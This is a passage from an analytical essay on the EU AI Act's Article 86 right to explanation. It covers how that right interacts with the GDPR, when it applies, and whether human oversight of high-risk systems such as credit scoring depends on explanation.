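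Paragraph 3 has caused more argument. Under it, Article 86 applies "only to the extent that" EU law does not otherwise provide the right, and the CJEU has now found a right to explanation in the GDPR. The consumer organisation BEUC states in a footnote to *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR right does. AlgoSoc also gives the GDPR precedence, and Nannini, in *Habemus a Right to an Explanation*, identifies the GDPR as the law to which paragraph 3 refers.

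Metikoš and Ausloos, by contrast, regard Article 86 as a right that people can use in addition to the one in the GDPR. *Déjà vu?* (2025), which compares Article 86 with Article 22 of the GDPR, also concludes that Article 86 complements the older provision. Hospes and colleagues agree, arguing that Article 15 of the GDPR requires information about the logic and consequences of the processing but does not expressly require the controller to describe the system's role in the procedure. They acknowledge that the drafting history counts against their view, because Parliament's text had stated that the two rights were independent and the legislators replaced that statement with Article 86(3).

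The words "to the extent" suggest an intermediate reading, in which Article 86 adds whatever explanation the GDPR does not provide. The choice of reading makes little difference if no human reviewed a refusal, because there is no human contribution to explain. It matters more in the situation the CJEU considered in SCHUFA, where a human signs a decision largely determined by a score. The GDPR entitles the customer to an explanation of the score, but only Article 86 expressly covers how the score fitted into the whole procedure, including the signature.

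Paragraph 3 causes no difficulty in two other situations, because the GDPR right does not apply to them. The first is a decision that is not solely automated. This is usually the case in AlgoSoc's example, where a public body's algorithm picks out people suspected of fraud and officials then investigate each of them. The second is a decision that relies on anonymised or aggregated data, such as anonymised location records, which fall outside the GDPR because it protects only personal data.

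### What the bank has to explain

Hospes and colleagues, drawing on German-language commentaries, understand "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure" as the division of labour between people and the system. On this reading, the bank would have to explain at what stage and for what purpose it uses the system, how much of the decision the system determined, how much discretion the officer had to depart from its output, and how the officer used that discretion in this case. A truthful explanation would therefore show if the officer had simply confirmed the system's output.

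Under Article 86, the bank needs a record of the officer's oversight to explain the decision, whereas people often argue that the officer needs an explanation to oversee the system. The system's logs may show that the officer clicked "confirm" after three minutes, but they probably do not show why the officer agreed, and Article 86 does not expressly require anyone to record those reasons.

The "main elements of the decision taken" are less clear. The decision is the bank's refusal, not the system's output. Its main elements therefore include the bank's 8 per cent limit, even though that is not part of the model, and anything important that the officer considered independently. Commentators disagree about whether the bank must also explain why the estimate was 11 per cent. According to Hospes and colleagues, Hacker doubts that Article 86 generally requires "feature salience", an account of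 which inputs influenced the output most, but would include those inputs where they are themselves main elements of the decision. Hospes and colleagues would normally include the weight of the most important factors, because this can reveal discrimination, but they don't think the bank has to hand over the whole algorithm.

They also want the bank to disclose the input data, even though the legislators deleted those words from Parliament's draft. They argue that recital 171 requires an explanation to give people a basis for exercising their rights, and that people can do little without knowing what data the bank used. This reading is strained, given the deletion. They also overstate the borrower's need for this disclosure, because Article 15 of the GDPR already gives access to personal data. Their reply that some input data is not personal is stronger outside consumer credit.

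On the narrowest reading, a letter like this might satisfy Article 86:

> We use an AI system to estimate the risk that applicants will not repay. It estimated your risk at 11 per cent, and our limit is 8 per cent. A loan officer reviewed the result and confirmed the refusal.

The letter covers the system's role and the immediate ground for refusal, but gives the applicant almost nothing to check. "Reviewed" could mean an hour's work or one click. A good answer would be more specific:

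> Our AI system estimated an 11 per cent chance that you would not repay this loan. We refuse applicants above 8 per cent unless a loan officer finds a reason to depart from the estimate. The officer saw the estimate before spending three minutes on your file, and found no such reason. The officer did not compare the system's data with your documents. Your card balance of €6,000 and nine months of unemployment in 2025 raised the estimate most. The estimate would have been below 8 per cent if your balance had been €2,000 lower or if you had not been unemployed. If either fact is wrong, you can write to us and a different officer will reconsider your application.

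An applicant who spent those nine months on parental leave now knows what went wrong, and that the officer could have noticed it. If the bank's software approximates the model badly, the letter's second paragraph will be wrong, however clearly it is written. The offer to reconsider goes beyond Article 86, which grants a right to an explanation but not the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision found in Article 22(3) of the GDPR.

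Article 86 also sets no deadline, form or fee. Hospes and colleagues recommend applying the GDPR's rules, under which the bank would normally answer free of charge within a month and could take two more months for a complex request.

### How much the right can achieve

In *The Right to Explanation in the AI Act* (2026), Kaminski and Malgieri, who both took part in the GDPR debate, devote a chapter to the new right. Metikoš and Ausloos approach it through GDPR cases from courts and data protection authorities across the EU. They expect Article 86 to raise the same questions as those cases: who has the right, what an explanation must contain and how to balance it against other interests. The GDPR cases should help interpret "meaningful", which appears in both laws, but they are a less obvious guide to the system's "role", a term with no equivalent in Article 15 of the GDPR.

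*The Right to Explanation* (Dirutigliano and Baldini, 2025) defends the right as a corrective for unfairness. Dirutigliano and Baldini argue that opacity, bias and reliance on correlations leave an affected person knowing far less than the decision-maker. For instance, a model may score dog owners lower because they tend to be less creditworthy, which few applicants would guess. Access to data does not help people who cannot interpret it, so they want structured explanations that people can understand and act on. They also point to the EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive, which gives people who work through digital platforms a right to human review that includes an explanation. Parliament had wanted a similar combination in the GDPR in 2013.

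*An Uninterpretable Right* (2025) starts from much the same facts about machine learning but reaches a far more pessimistic conclusion. It argues that legal explanations assume a decision has causes people can understand and reasons that justify it, and that most modern models cannot meaningfully supply either. On this view, counterfactuals do not solve the problem. It may be true that an applicant would have got a loan if they had not owned a dog, but that does not make owning a dog a legitimate ground for refusal. The paper therefore proposes a four-part test for legal explanations that links transparency to justification. It accepts that explanations can help people audit a system, but not that they are a sufficient legal basis for accountability.

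This is a serious objection to relying on an explanation of the 11 per cent. It is a weaker objection to relying on an explanation of the system's role, because a bank can say what its officer did even if the model is opaque.

Nannini is more concerned with conflicts of interest and feasibility. Affected people want enough information to contest a decision, companies want to protect their trade secrets, and it is difficult to produce the kinds of explanation the law requires with existing technical methods. Article 86 makes the conflict over secrecy worse because the deployer must give the explanation, but the provider often has the information needed for it. AlgoSoc suggests that an affected person might sometimes do better to ask a national court for the system's technical documentation and logs. Article 86 has the advantage that people can use it without starting a lawsuit.

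BEUC, which had campaigned for the right to explanation in Article 86, wants EU guidelines to make it effective. It proposes linking the right to Article 85, which lets people complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. A consumer would first ask for an explanation, then complain if it suggested a breach, such as a lack of effective human oversight. BEUC also wants deployers to explain significant decisions without being asked, and to give reasons promptly if they refuse to explain.

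Guidelines could clarify what an explanation must contain, but they could hardly create a duty to provide one unasked. This is because Article 86 gives people a right to "obtain" an explanation, and Hospes and colleagues conclude that they have to ask for it. BEUC itself suggests new legislation if guidelines prove insufficient. The 2026 amendment added deployers' duties under Article 26 to the topics on which the Commission must issue guidelines, but did not add Article 86.

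### Whether the right applies yet

Article 86 appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date, although most of the rules for Annex III systems will not apply until 2 December 2027. The amending regulation that the European Union adopted in July postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. It did not change Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a briefing by the law firm Steptoe, notes that obligations the amendment does not specifically address keep their original dates.

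If so, applicants have a right to an explanation before the rules that support it apply. The software company does not yet have to give the bank the information that Article 13 requires, and the bank does not yet have to assign an overseer under Article 26. The bank also does not yet have to tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system, so few of them will know that they can ask for an explanation.

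It is also uncertain whether any system is legally "high-risk" yet, because Article 6, which gives Annex III systems that status, is in the postponed Section 1. On a strict reading, Article 86 therefore applies to no system until December 2027. Since Article 86 refers directly to Annex III, it could also be read as already covering the systems listed there. But the exemptions for low-risk systems are in Article 6 too, so this reading would make the right temporarily wider than the legislators intended.

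The exemption for existing systems, in Article 111(2), is a bigger obstacle. As amended, it covers the "operators" of these systems, which include deployers such as the bank. A system counts as existing if it was on the market or in service before "the date of application of Chapter III". If that date is 2 December 2027, every Annex III system in use today is an existing system. Read literally, Article 111(2) would then exempt the bank from Article 86 for the next year, and afterwards for as long as the system's design stayed substantially the same. Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* described Article 111 as a structural gap in the law while the amendment was under negotiation.

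Two points support a narrower reading of the exemption. First, Recital 39 of the amendment presents it as extra time for providers and mentions their certification duties, whereas a bank can explain a refusal without anyone redesigning the system. Second, the sections of Chapter III do not all start to apply on the same date. The consolidated Article 113, in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, gives 2 August 2025 for Section 4, well before the postponed sections.

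Law firms' summaries do little to clarify when Article 86 applies. DAC Beachcroft discusses other transparency duties that took effect in August but does not discuss Article 86, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) covers the delay and the exemption without mentioning Article 86. The Commission's final guidelines on classifying high-risk systems, due by the end of 2026, may clarify what Annex III covers, but they cannot settle when Article 86 applies.

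The best argument that the right already applies is that the legislators listed the sections they were postponing and did not include it. However, the wording of Article 111(2) gives a bank a respectable ground for refusing to provide an explanation, at least until the CJEU rules on the point. The court already has a reference from Bulgaria concerning Article 86. In the meantime, a borrower refused by a machine alone can use the GDPR, but a borrower whose file an officer really considered may have to wait for a ruling.

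## The view that oversight requires explanation

Article 86 makes explanation depend partly on oversight. Philosophers, lawyers and regulators more often argue the reverse, that a loan officer cannot oversee a scoring system without an explanation of its scores. Most of them put the claim in a sentence or two. Set out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. Overseeing a system means being able to correct it when it goes wrong.
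2. To correct it, the overseer has to recognise when it is wrong.
3. To recognise that it is wrong, the overseer has to know why it produced its output.
4. So nobody can oversee a system whose outputs nobody can explain.

The conclusion follows if the first three steps are true. The first is close to Article 14 of the AI Act, which lists the powers to override a system and to stop it. The second has a small exception, because an overseer may halt a system as a precaution without knowing whether any output is wrong, for instance when a data supplier reports a fault. But an overseer who only did this would correct few mistakes. Whether the argument succeeds therefore depends almost entirely on the third step.

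Autonomy seems to strengthen this view, because the more a system does alone, the fewer chances a person has to notice a fault by other means. A loan officer who reads the file may find an employer's letter about parental leave and realise, without any explanation of the score, that the system has counted those months as unemployment. If the bank replaces the officer with three people watching a dashboard, they will notice if the refusal rate jumps from 20 to 35 per cent, but they will not see the letter. If they then review fifty refusals, a list of the facts that counted most against each applicant will show them where to look.

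Autonomy also poses a problem for the argument, because it removes most occasions for anyone to read an explanation. Explanations of ten thousand refusals a month give little help to a team that reads fifty of them.

### A disagreement about a job applicant

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) give the most careful defence of the third step in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. They start from the widely held view that people are directly morally responsible for an action only if they are in a position to know what they are doing. If someone flips a light switch and an unforeseeable fault electrocutes a neighbour, that person is responsible for flipping the switch but not for the electrocution.

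Their example is Herbert, a human resources manager who makes the final hiring decisions with advice from an AI system. Because the system is biased, it recommends rejecting April, a Black woman. A trustworthy body has accredited the system, so Herbert reasonably believes it is sound and follows the advice. He knows he is rejecting April but cannot know he is discriminating against her, so he is not responsible for the discrimination. If the system had shown him that April's university, hobbies and postcode weighed most against her, he might have noticed that the university was historically Black and compared her with similar candidates.

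In a second version, Herbert has read the applications himself and put April in his top three. She has good grades from Yale and relevant experience, speaks a foreign language and has worked abroad. The system places her only in the top ten. It may be biased, or it may have found that people with this combination of qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Without the system's reasons, Herbert cannot tell which. Baum and colleagues conclude that his decision will be arbitrary whether he keeps April or drops her.

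They argue from this that unexplained advice is either pointless or unusable. When Herbert and the system agree, or when his own reasons are conclusive, the advice changes nothing. When the two disagree and his reasons are not conclusive, the advice could improve his decision, but only if he can compare the system's reasons with his own.

The first half of the dilemma is too strong, since agreement between two judges who reached their views independently is evidence that both are right. The second half is more persuasive. It describes the situation in which an overseer is most useful, because an overseer can correct a system only by disagreeing with it.

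Baum and colleagues also say that the explanation Herbert needs should be faithful, giving the considerations that led to the system's output even where they are mistaken. They add that it need not list all of them, because people explain their own actions to each other with one or two reasons.

They limit their claim to moral responsibility and leave open whether it also holds for legal accountability. They accept that a system with no human in the loop may be preferable where the stakes are very low or there is no time to hand over control, as in some driving emergencies. They apply their conclusion to "many" disagreements rather than all.

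### Policy documents and legal commentary

Official documents are less definite than the step-by-step argument. The EU's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), written by the High-Level Expert Group, made explicability one of four ethical principles and human agency and oversight one of seven practical requirements, but did not make oversight conditional on explanation. According to the summary *European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), the group considered the need for explicability "highly dependent on the context" and on how severe the consequences of a wrong output would be. It accepted that black-box systems might need other measures instead, such as traceability, auditing and openness about what the system can do.

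The group treated oversight just as flexibly. In a passage quoted in the law firm Kramer Levin's briefing *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, it called for more extensive testing and stricter governance "the less oversight a human can exercise". The group therefore allowed auditing to make up for missing explanations and testing to make up for missing oversight, and neither concession fits the claim that explanation is strictly necessary for oversight.

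Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi denied that the GDPR contained a right to explanation, but still thought that explanation mattered for control. In *Transparent, explainable, and accountable AI for robotics* (2017), they called for better methods to certify, explain and audit inscrutable systems. Explanation is one of these three tools, and an inspector can certify or audit a robot by testing its behaviour.

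Griesel and Matschak (2025), in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, come much closer to the third step. They reason that people can oversee an AI system only if they can evaluate its output and correct its errors, and that information about how the system reached the output is "an important prerequisite" for this. They look to explainable AI (techniques for explaining opaque models) for that information. But they warn that such explanations can be wrong and leave users with "ersatz understanding", the mistaken feeling of having understood a system. They also cite experiments in which explanations made people's decisions worse.

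The EDPS recommends that a system's decisions be explainable, but it also includes the belief that explainable AI improves human oversight in its list of "flawed assumptions". These positions are compatible if explanation is necessary for good oversight but does not guarantee it. The EDPS says explainability tools mostly clarify routine decisions and may not reveal that a system is unreliable in an unusual case, which is when the overseer matters most.

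Its reason for wanting explanations anyway helps test the third step. It observes that in credit scoring or assessments of job performance, overseers often "lack a natural baseline" for judging a decision independently. Someone checking whether a photograph shows a person driving can look at the photograph. A loan officer cannot see in the same way that an applicant's risk is 11 per cent, and the bank will never find out whether someone it refused would have repaid. The third step is therefore false for the photograph and plausible for the loan. For high-stakes decisions like the loan, the EDPS sees clear advantages in models that people can understand without a separate tool, such as decision trees. The CJEU's 2022 judgment on airline passenger records also counted opacity against self-learning systems.

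### The four conditions of effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold:

- **Causal power.** The overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A loan officer whose overrides the bank's software silently discards does not have it.
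- **Epistemic access.** The overseer knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and which action would help.
- **Self-control.** The overseer can choose an action and carry it out. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can a job so dull that nobody could keep their mind on it.
- **Fitting intentions.** The overseer wants to reduce the risk. A racist official who overrides an admissions system whenever it ranks people of colour highly meets the other three conditions and makes matters worse.

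Explanation can improve epistemic access, but it cannot give an officer the authority to override a score or a reason to care about the applicant. Sterz and colleagues list eleven factors that can improve epistemic access, and methods for explaining a system fall under just one of them. The other factors include training, expertise in the subject, a well-designed job, and tools that select which outputs to review.

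They hold that overseers need only know enough to achieve their objectives, even if they are unsure or ignorant about some things. A worker who sees a factory robot's arm swinging towards a colleague knows enough to press the stop button, and could not use an explanation of the robot's motion planning in the half-second available.

The framework nevertheless gives Baum and colleagues some support. Sterz and colleagues define moral responsibility by the first three conditions, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. If Herbert is not responsible for rejecting April because he doesn't know the system's reasons, then he is not overseeing the system effectively either. Kevin Baum co-wrote both papers, but the later one, with Sterz, makes a weaker claim. Baum and colleagues held that a human decision-maker needs explanations, while Sterz and colleagues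 propose that explainability "could arguably" improve epistemic access.

### The wording of Articles 13 and 14

Supporters of the necessity view can point to the word "interpret", which Article 13 applies to deployers and Article 14(4)(c) to overseers. Paragraph (c) also mentions "interpretation tools and methods", which is hard to understand unless it refers to explainable AI techniques. Paragraph (a) requires overseers to be able to detect anomalies. One can argue that an 11 per cent score based on a misread year of parental leave is an anomaly that nobody can detect from the number alone.

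But a person can interpret an output correctly without being able to explain it. A nurse who reads 39.5 °C on a thermometer interprets it correctly by knowing that it means a high fever and that the device can be off by a few tenths of a degree. The nurse does not need to know how the sensor works or why the patient is ill. Similarly, an officer could interpret 11 per cent correctly by knowing what counts as default, over what period, and how often borrowers with that score have defaulted.

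The drafting history supports this narrower reading. As Griesel and Matschak recount, the European Commission's 2021 proposal required overseers to "fully understand" the system's capacities and limitations. Parliament asked only for sufficient understanding, partly because full understanding is hardly feasible, and the negotiators settled on a proper understanding of the relevant capacities and limitations. Paragraph (c) became weaker too. The proposal required providers to consider "in particular" the system's characteristics and the available interpretation tools. In the version that Parliament approved in 2024, which Sterz and colleagues quote, the tools appear only as an example. Overseers also need all these abilities only to the extent that is "appropriate and proportionate".

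Sterz and colleagues point out that Article 14(4) mentions the system's output but never its input, although understanding the input can be just as important. In the loan example, an officer who could see that the system had recorded nine months of unemployment would catch the mistake without an explanation of how the model weighed that figure. Showing the input is also technically trivial, whereas a faithful explanation of the model may be very hard to produce.

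### Robbins's catch-22

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, gives one of the clearest statements of the view that oversight requires explanation, before arguing against it. In his account, people want AI to be explicable so that they can keep control of it. Knowing why an algorithm reached a decision lets a person "accept, disregard, challenge, or overrule" it. He therefore argues that the explanation should go to whoever uses the system. A loan applicant who learns that a high debt-to-income ratio led to the refusal cannot judge whether the ratio was high enough to justify it, but someone who knows lending can.

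Robbins illustrates the catch with the same example. If the system explains that it rejected an applicant for being short and living in a mainly dark-skinned neighbourhood, the officer overturns the decision. If it explains another decision by low debts relative to savings and a high income relative to rent, the officer approves it. In both cases the officer must already know which considerations are acceptable. But then, Robbins argues, the bank could write those considerations into an ordinary program, which would be transparent from the start, and would not need machine learning.

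This objection is weak because recognising a good reason is easier than listing all the good reasons in advance. An officer can know that debt is relevant and height is not without knowing how much a given debt should count for a 30-year-old freelancer with irregular income and no rent to pay. Machine learning supplies those weights and combinations, and the explanation lets the officer veto the ones that are plainly wrong.

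An explanation can also alert the overseer to a consideration they had not thought of but can assess. Herbert did not know that people with April's qualifications tend to leave early. Once told, he can ask whether this is true and whether it matters for the post. Robbins anticipates such a case, in which a diagnostic system relies on a patient's eye colour. He replies that doctors would test the link and, if it held up, add it to a conventional program. That may work for one striking discovery, but it is much less practical for a model that combines two hundred facts and that the bank refits every year.

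Robbins's conclusion is in one respect stricter than the view he criticises. He thinks that some decisions, including the refusal of a loan, require an explanation whoever makes them, and that opaque machine learning should not make those decisions at all. He does not claim that an officer could oversee an opaque credit model well enough. The AI Act instead permits such models and requires human oversight of them. The Act does not cover programs that only execute rules written by people, so a bank that followed Robbins's advice might avoid the oversight duty.

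### Can a track record replace an explanation?

The philosopher Alex John London challenges the third step more directly in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and it is still uncertain why lithium steadies mood. Doctors were justified in prescribing these drugs because experience and trials had shown that they worked. London argues that medicine should likewise require diagnostic AI to be proven accurate for a defined use. Demanding explanations could lead hospitals to choose a less accurate system and harm patients.

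Two of Robbins's examples support London. The first, a system that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest, was right 93 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for human operators. It was also about 30 seconds faster, which may save a caller's life. The second is a program that classifies moles better than dermatologists do but performs poorly on dark skin. Robbins points out that the program does not use skin colour as a reason for its decisions, so explaining them would not expose the fault, whereas testing the program separately on different groups of patients would.

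Robbins also offers a reply, though he makes it in response to a different argument. If the best heart surgeon in the world leaves a sponge inside a patient, nobody would call that a good decision because the best surgeon made it. A track record is evidence of how a surgeon or a system performs in general, but an overseer has to judge one case.

Some simple arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose that Herbert and the system each answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether April belongs on the shortlist, and that their errors are independent. Let s be the chance that the system is right and h the chance that Herbert is right. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the system is

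s(1 − h) / [s(1 − h) + h(1 − s)]

| What Herbert knows | s | h | Chance that the system is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both have the same record | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| The system has a better record | 90% | 80% | 69% |
| The system is weak on this type of applicant | 60% | 80% | 27% |

In the first row, as Baum and colleagues say, Herbert might as well toss a coin. They concede in a footnote that a track record can sometimes settle a disagreement, as it does in the second row. But if all Herbert knows is that the system is usually better than he is, he should defer to it every time they disagree, and his oversight becomes nominal. London's argument justifies relying on a system but gives no one grounds for overriding it.

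The third row is different. Here Herbert has a good reason to override the system, although he still has no idea why it ranked April where it did. He only needs to know that tests found it unreliable for applicants like her, perhaps because few of them were in its training data. (The calculation also assumes that he formed his view before he saw the system's, since people's judgements drift towards a number they have been shown.)

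Such knowledge is not always available. Baum and colleagues note that it is hard to establish a track record for a task like hiring, where nobody learns how the rejected candidates would have done. Developers often lack the data on protected characteristics, such as sexual orientation, needed to test for bias. And even a well-tested system can fail when several features of a case combine in an unusual way.

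### A weak and a strong version

The third step therefore has two versions. In the weak version, overseers must know what the system's outputs mean, where it is unreliable and what failure looks like. This is system-level knowledge, and much of it can come from testing. In the strong version, overseers need a case-level explanation, which gives a reason for each output.

The weak version is well supported. Article 14(4)(a) comes close to stating it, and the third row of the table shows why an overseer who lacks this knowledge has little basis for stepping in. But the weak version would not satisfy Baum and colleagues, and it does not imply that nobody can oversee an unexplainable system, because a provider can find the limits of such a system by testing it.

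The strong version holds only for decisions where the overseer has time to read a reason, enough expertise to judge it, and no easier way to check the answer. Hiring and lending decisions often meet these conditions, but those involving emergency calls and photographs do not. The strong version would be unworkable as a general rule for autonomous systems. Lisanne Bainbridge, whose 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* the EDPS quotes, observed that companies automate a task because the computer does it better, then ask a person to check that the computer is doing it properly. She argued that this gives the person "an impossible task", because no operator can verify in real time that the computer is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

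Designers can reduce the load by asking for human judgement only where it is likely to help. Sterz and colleagues describe conformal prediction, in which the system produces a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. The system proceeds alone if the set contains a single answer, and otherwise a person chooses among the answers. For certain tasks, this makes the combined decisions more accurate. A bank using this method could provide explanations only for the cases that a person decides.

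This would not have helped the applicant on parental leave. A model that counts those months as unemployment may still give its score high confidence, so the case would never reach an officer. The instructions for use would not list the fault among the known limits if the provider had never tested for it. To find it, someone would have to examine what that particular refusal was based on.

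## The view that explanation and oversight are separate safeguards

The applicant is best placed to examine that refusal because they know about the parental leave and have a strong reason to check the decision. This suggests a division of labour in which overseers monitor the system on behalf of everyone it might harm, while an explanation lets one person check one decision. On this view, neither duty implies the other. A bank could monitor its scoring system well without explaining its decisions to applicants, or the reverse.

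### Product safety and individual rights

Much of the AI Act works like the law on lifts or toys, which makes the manufacturer responsible for a product's safety before anyone uses it. Cutter's *Explain Yourself* describes the right to explanation as an exception. The deployer owes the explanation, because only the deployer has the context to understand what part the system played in the decision.

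Article 14 fits the product-safety pattern. A provider that sells a credit-scoring system with no means of overriding it breaches the article even if nobody has yet applied for a loan. Article 86 applies only once a person affected by a decision considers it harmful and requests an explanation. It is in a different chapter of the AI Act, under the heading "Remedies". An article's position proves little, but the drafting history also supports treating the two safeguards as separate, since the Commission's 2021 proposal contained the oversight duty but no right to explanation.

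Article 14 also protects fundamental rights, which makes the contrast less sharp. But it does so by lowering the risk for everyone exposed to the system, and it doesn't entitle a refused applicant to demand anything from the bank.

Under the 2026 amendment, oversight requirements for machinery will move from the AI Act to the Machinery Regulation without a right to explanation. The European Union moved machinery into a part of Annex I where product-specific laws largely replace the AI Act, so Article 14 will not apply directly to an AI safety component in an industrial press. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation by August 2028. These include human oversight, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents, but no right to explanation. Article 86 never covered machinery, so the amendment did not remove an existing right, but the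 legislators evidently thought that a set of oversight rules could be complete without one.

The two duties also leave different evidence. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, reads Article 14 as requiring that a person be able to override the system, not merely be present. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, points out that a regulator cannot easily observe this ability and sees only that the deployer assigned and trained someone. An explanation, by contrast, arrives in a letter that the applicant can compare with the facts.

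### Five provisions compared

| Provision | Who owes it | To whom | What | When | Which systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 15(1)(h) | Controller | Affected person | An explanation of the procedure and of the result in that person's case | On request, usually after the decision | Any software that makes solely automated decisions with significant effects |
| GDPR Article 22 | Controller | Affected person | Limits on such decisions, plus human intervention and a chance to contest them | Limits before the decision, intervention after it | As for Article 15(1)(h) |
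| AI Act Article 13 | Provider | Deployer | A system whose output the deployer can interpret, with instructions on its accuracy, risks and oversight | Before use | High-risk systems |
| AI Act Article 14 | Provider, partly through measures for the deployer to carry out | Overseers, for the benefit of anyone at risk | The means to understand, monitor, override and stop the system | Designed before sale, exercised during use | High-risk systems |
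| AI Act Article 86 | Deployer | Affected person | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | On request, after the decision | High-risk systems in Annex III, except critical infrastructure |

None of these provisions requires the provider, which may know more about the model than anyone else, to tell the affected person anything.

The provisions also cover different systems. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems in critical infrastructure and medical devices, some of which could kill people, yet Article 86 gives nobody a right to an explanation of what those systems did. This is good evidence that Article 14 does not depend on Article 86. It is weaker evidence that oversight in general does not depend on explanation, because the operators of a gas network may need to know why their system closed a valve even though their customers have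 no right to be told.

The GDPR right can also apply where the AI Act's oversight requirement does not, because the right does not depend on the use of AI. A lender that automatically refuses applicants with a fixed formula in a spreadsheet owes them an explanation, but the AI Act does not require anyone to oversee the spreadsheet.

The GDPR right also stops applying once a loan officer genuinely makes the decision, while Article 14 of the AI Act continues to apply. The GDPR explanation therefore partly makes up for the absence of a person, which would be strange if human overseers needed that explanation to do their job. Article 86 of the AI Act weakens this argument because it applies whether or not a person took part in the decision.

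### Explainable AI in the draft and final Act

In *The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act*, Panigutti and colleagues (2023) concluded that the draft Act neither required explainable AI, which they considered technically limited, nor banned black-box models. They read the draft as relying on transparency, including documentation, and on human oversight, and illustrated this with software that supervises people taking exams. At the time, some commentators thought the Act would force companies to replace black-box models with transparent ones, while others thought companies might comply by adding explainable-AI techniques.

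Those who see explanation and oversight as separate safeguards read oversight as one way the Act deals with opaque systems. The argument that oversight requires explanation implies that opacity makes oversight impossible.

Their conclusion still holds for Articles 13 and 14 of the final text, which mention explanation features and interpretation tools without requiring either. In *From Regulation to Interaction*, Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci likewise find that the Act requires users to interpret outputs but offers no technical guidance on explainability. They think this gap leaves companies unsure how to comply, and they interviewed eight experts about how to fill it.

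It is less clear whether Article 86, which was not in the Commission's proposal, requires explainable AI. It names no technique, but commentators disagree about whether the "main elements" of a decision include the facts that most affected the score. If they do, a bank that uses a neural network can hardly comply without some method of explaining the network. The final Act may therefore require explainable AI in some cases, but the requirement would come from the applicant's right to an explanation, not from the duty of oversight.

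### Gates and switches

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers a theoretical basis for separating the duties of explanation and oversight. It is about where a person stands in the chain of causes that leads to a decision. Kevin Baum also co-wrote the earlier paper about Herbert, the manager who needs his hiring system's reasons.

Baum and Laux call a human in the loop "constitutive", meaning that no decision takes effect without that person, and a human on the loop "corrective", meaning that decisions take effect unless that person intervenes. The loan officer is constitutive because no refusals go out while the officer is away, whereas the dashboard team is corrective because refusals continue in its absence.

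The distinction separates two adjacent levels on a well-known scale of automation. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if a human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before acting. Baum and Laux consider the move from level 5 to level 6 a change in kind, though it is only one step on the scale.

Baum and Laux define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared and in a position to monitor a system consciously and to intervene so as to reduce its risks substantially. On this definition, oversight is always corrective. An officer who has to click "approve" on every file is part of the process, and does not become an overseer by clicking without thinking. They conclude that a well-run team able to stop the system, as Article 14 of the AI Act demands, may protect people better than the human approval before each decision that Article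 22 of the GDPR seems to call for.

Corrective involvement takes three forms, which differ in timing:

- **Synchronous.** The overseer can step in before a decision takes effect.
- **Asynchronous.** The overseer reviews past decisions, perhaps in a weekly audit, and changes how the system will behave in future.
- **Anticipatory.** The overseer sets limits in advance, such as a maximum loan that the system may refuse by itself, and revises them in the light of experience.

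Only a synchronous overseer can change an individual decision. The other two oversee the process as a whole, so the reason for any one output may be of little use to them. Even synchronous oversight can work without such reasons. In one of the paper's examples, an operator watches overall figures and camera feeds from a fleet of warehouse robots, and intervenes based on an independent judgement about the warehouse, without following the robots' planning. Similarly, an overseer could watch error rates and stop a system without knowing why it produced any of its outputs.

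Baum and Laux say that overseers need suitable information, abilities and authority, but their taxonomy does not specify what the information should be. They do not argue that overseers can do without explanations. Their taxonomy also suggests a risk in learning too much from the system. A hospital clinician who has worked with an early-warning system for years may come to see patients' risks the way the system scores them, and so lose some of the independence that oversight requires.

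The taxonomy does not fit the Act perfectly. The two people who must confirm a remote biometric match under Article 14(5) are gates by Baum and Laux's definition, although the article is headed "Human oversight". Article 14(4)(b) also covers people who make decisions based on a system's recommendation. Baum and Laux say they are not interpreting the Act's terms, and they accept that one person can be both gate and switch. For such cases they recommend layers of oversight, so that someone independent of the officer reviews the overall pattern. Their account works well for the dashboard team but does not show that the officer, who has to judge each file, can do so without reasons.

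### Suspending a system without knowing why it fails

Suppose the bank lets its system refuse applicants automatically. It normally refuses 12 per cent of those over 60, or 48 out of 400 a week. One week it refuses 96, while the rate for younger applicants stays the same. If nothing had changed, the weekly number would typically vary by only six or seven:

√(400 × 0.12 × 0.88) ≈ 6.5

An increase of 48 is more than seven times that, so the team can rule out chance and suspend the system. The team has then used its Article 14 powers to detect an anomaly and stop the system without knowing why any of the 96 people were refused.

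The team can't yet tell whether the system is at fault, because the bank might have attracted riskier applicants by advertising larger loans to pensioners. Stopping first and investigating later is reasonable, but it delays loans to people who would have qualified. To restart the system safely, the bank needs to find the cause. Article 14 refers to "detecting and addressing" anomalies, and addressing one usually requires a diagnosis. Engineers compare the data from before and after the change and find that a supplier has altered its code for pension income, so the system now reads that income as zero. The bank gets this system-level explanation only after it has stopped the system.

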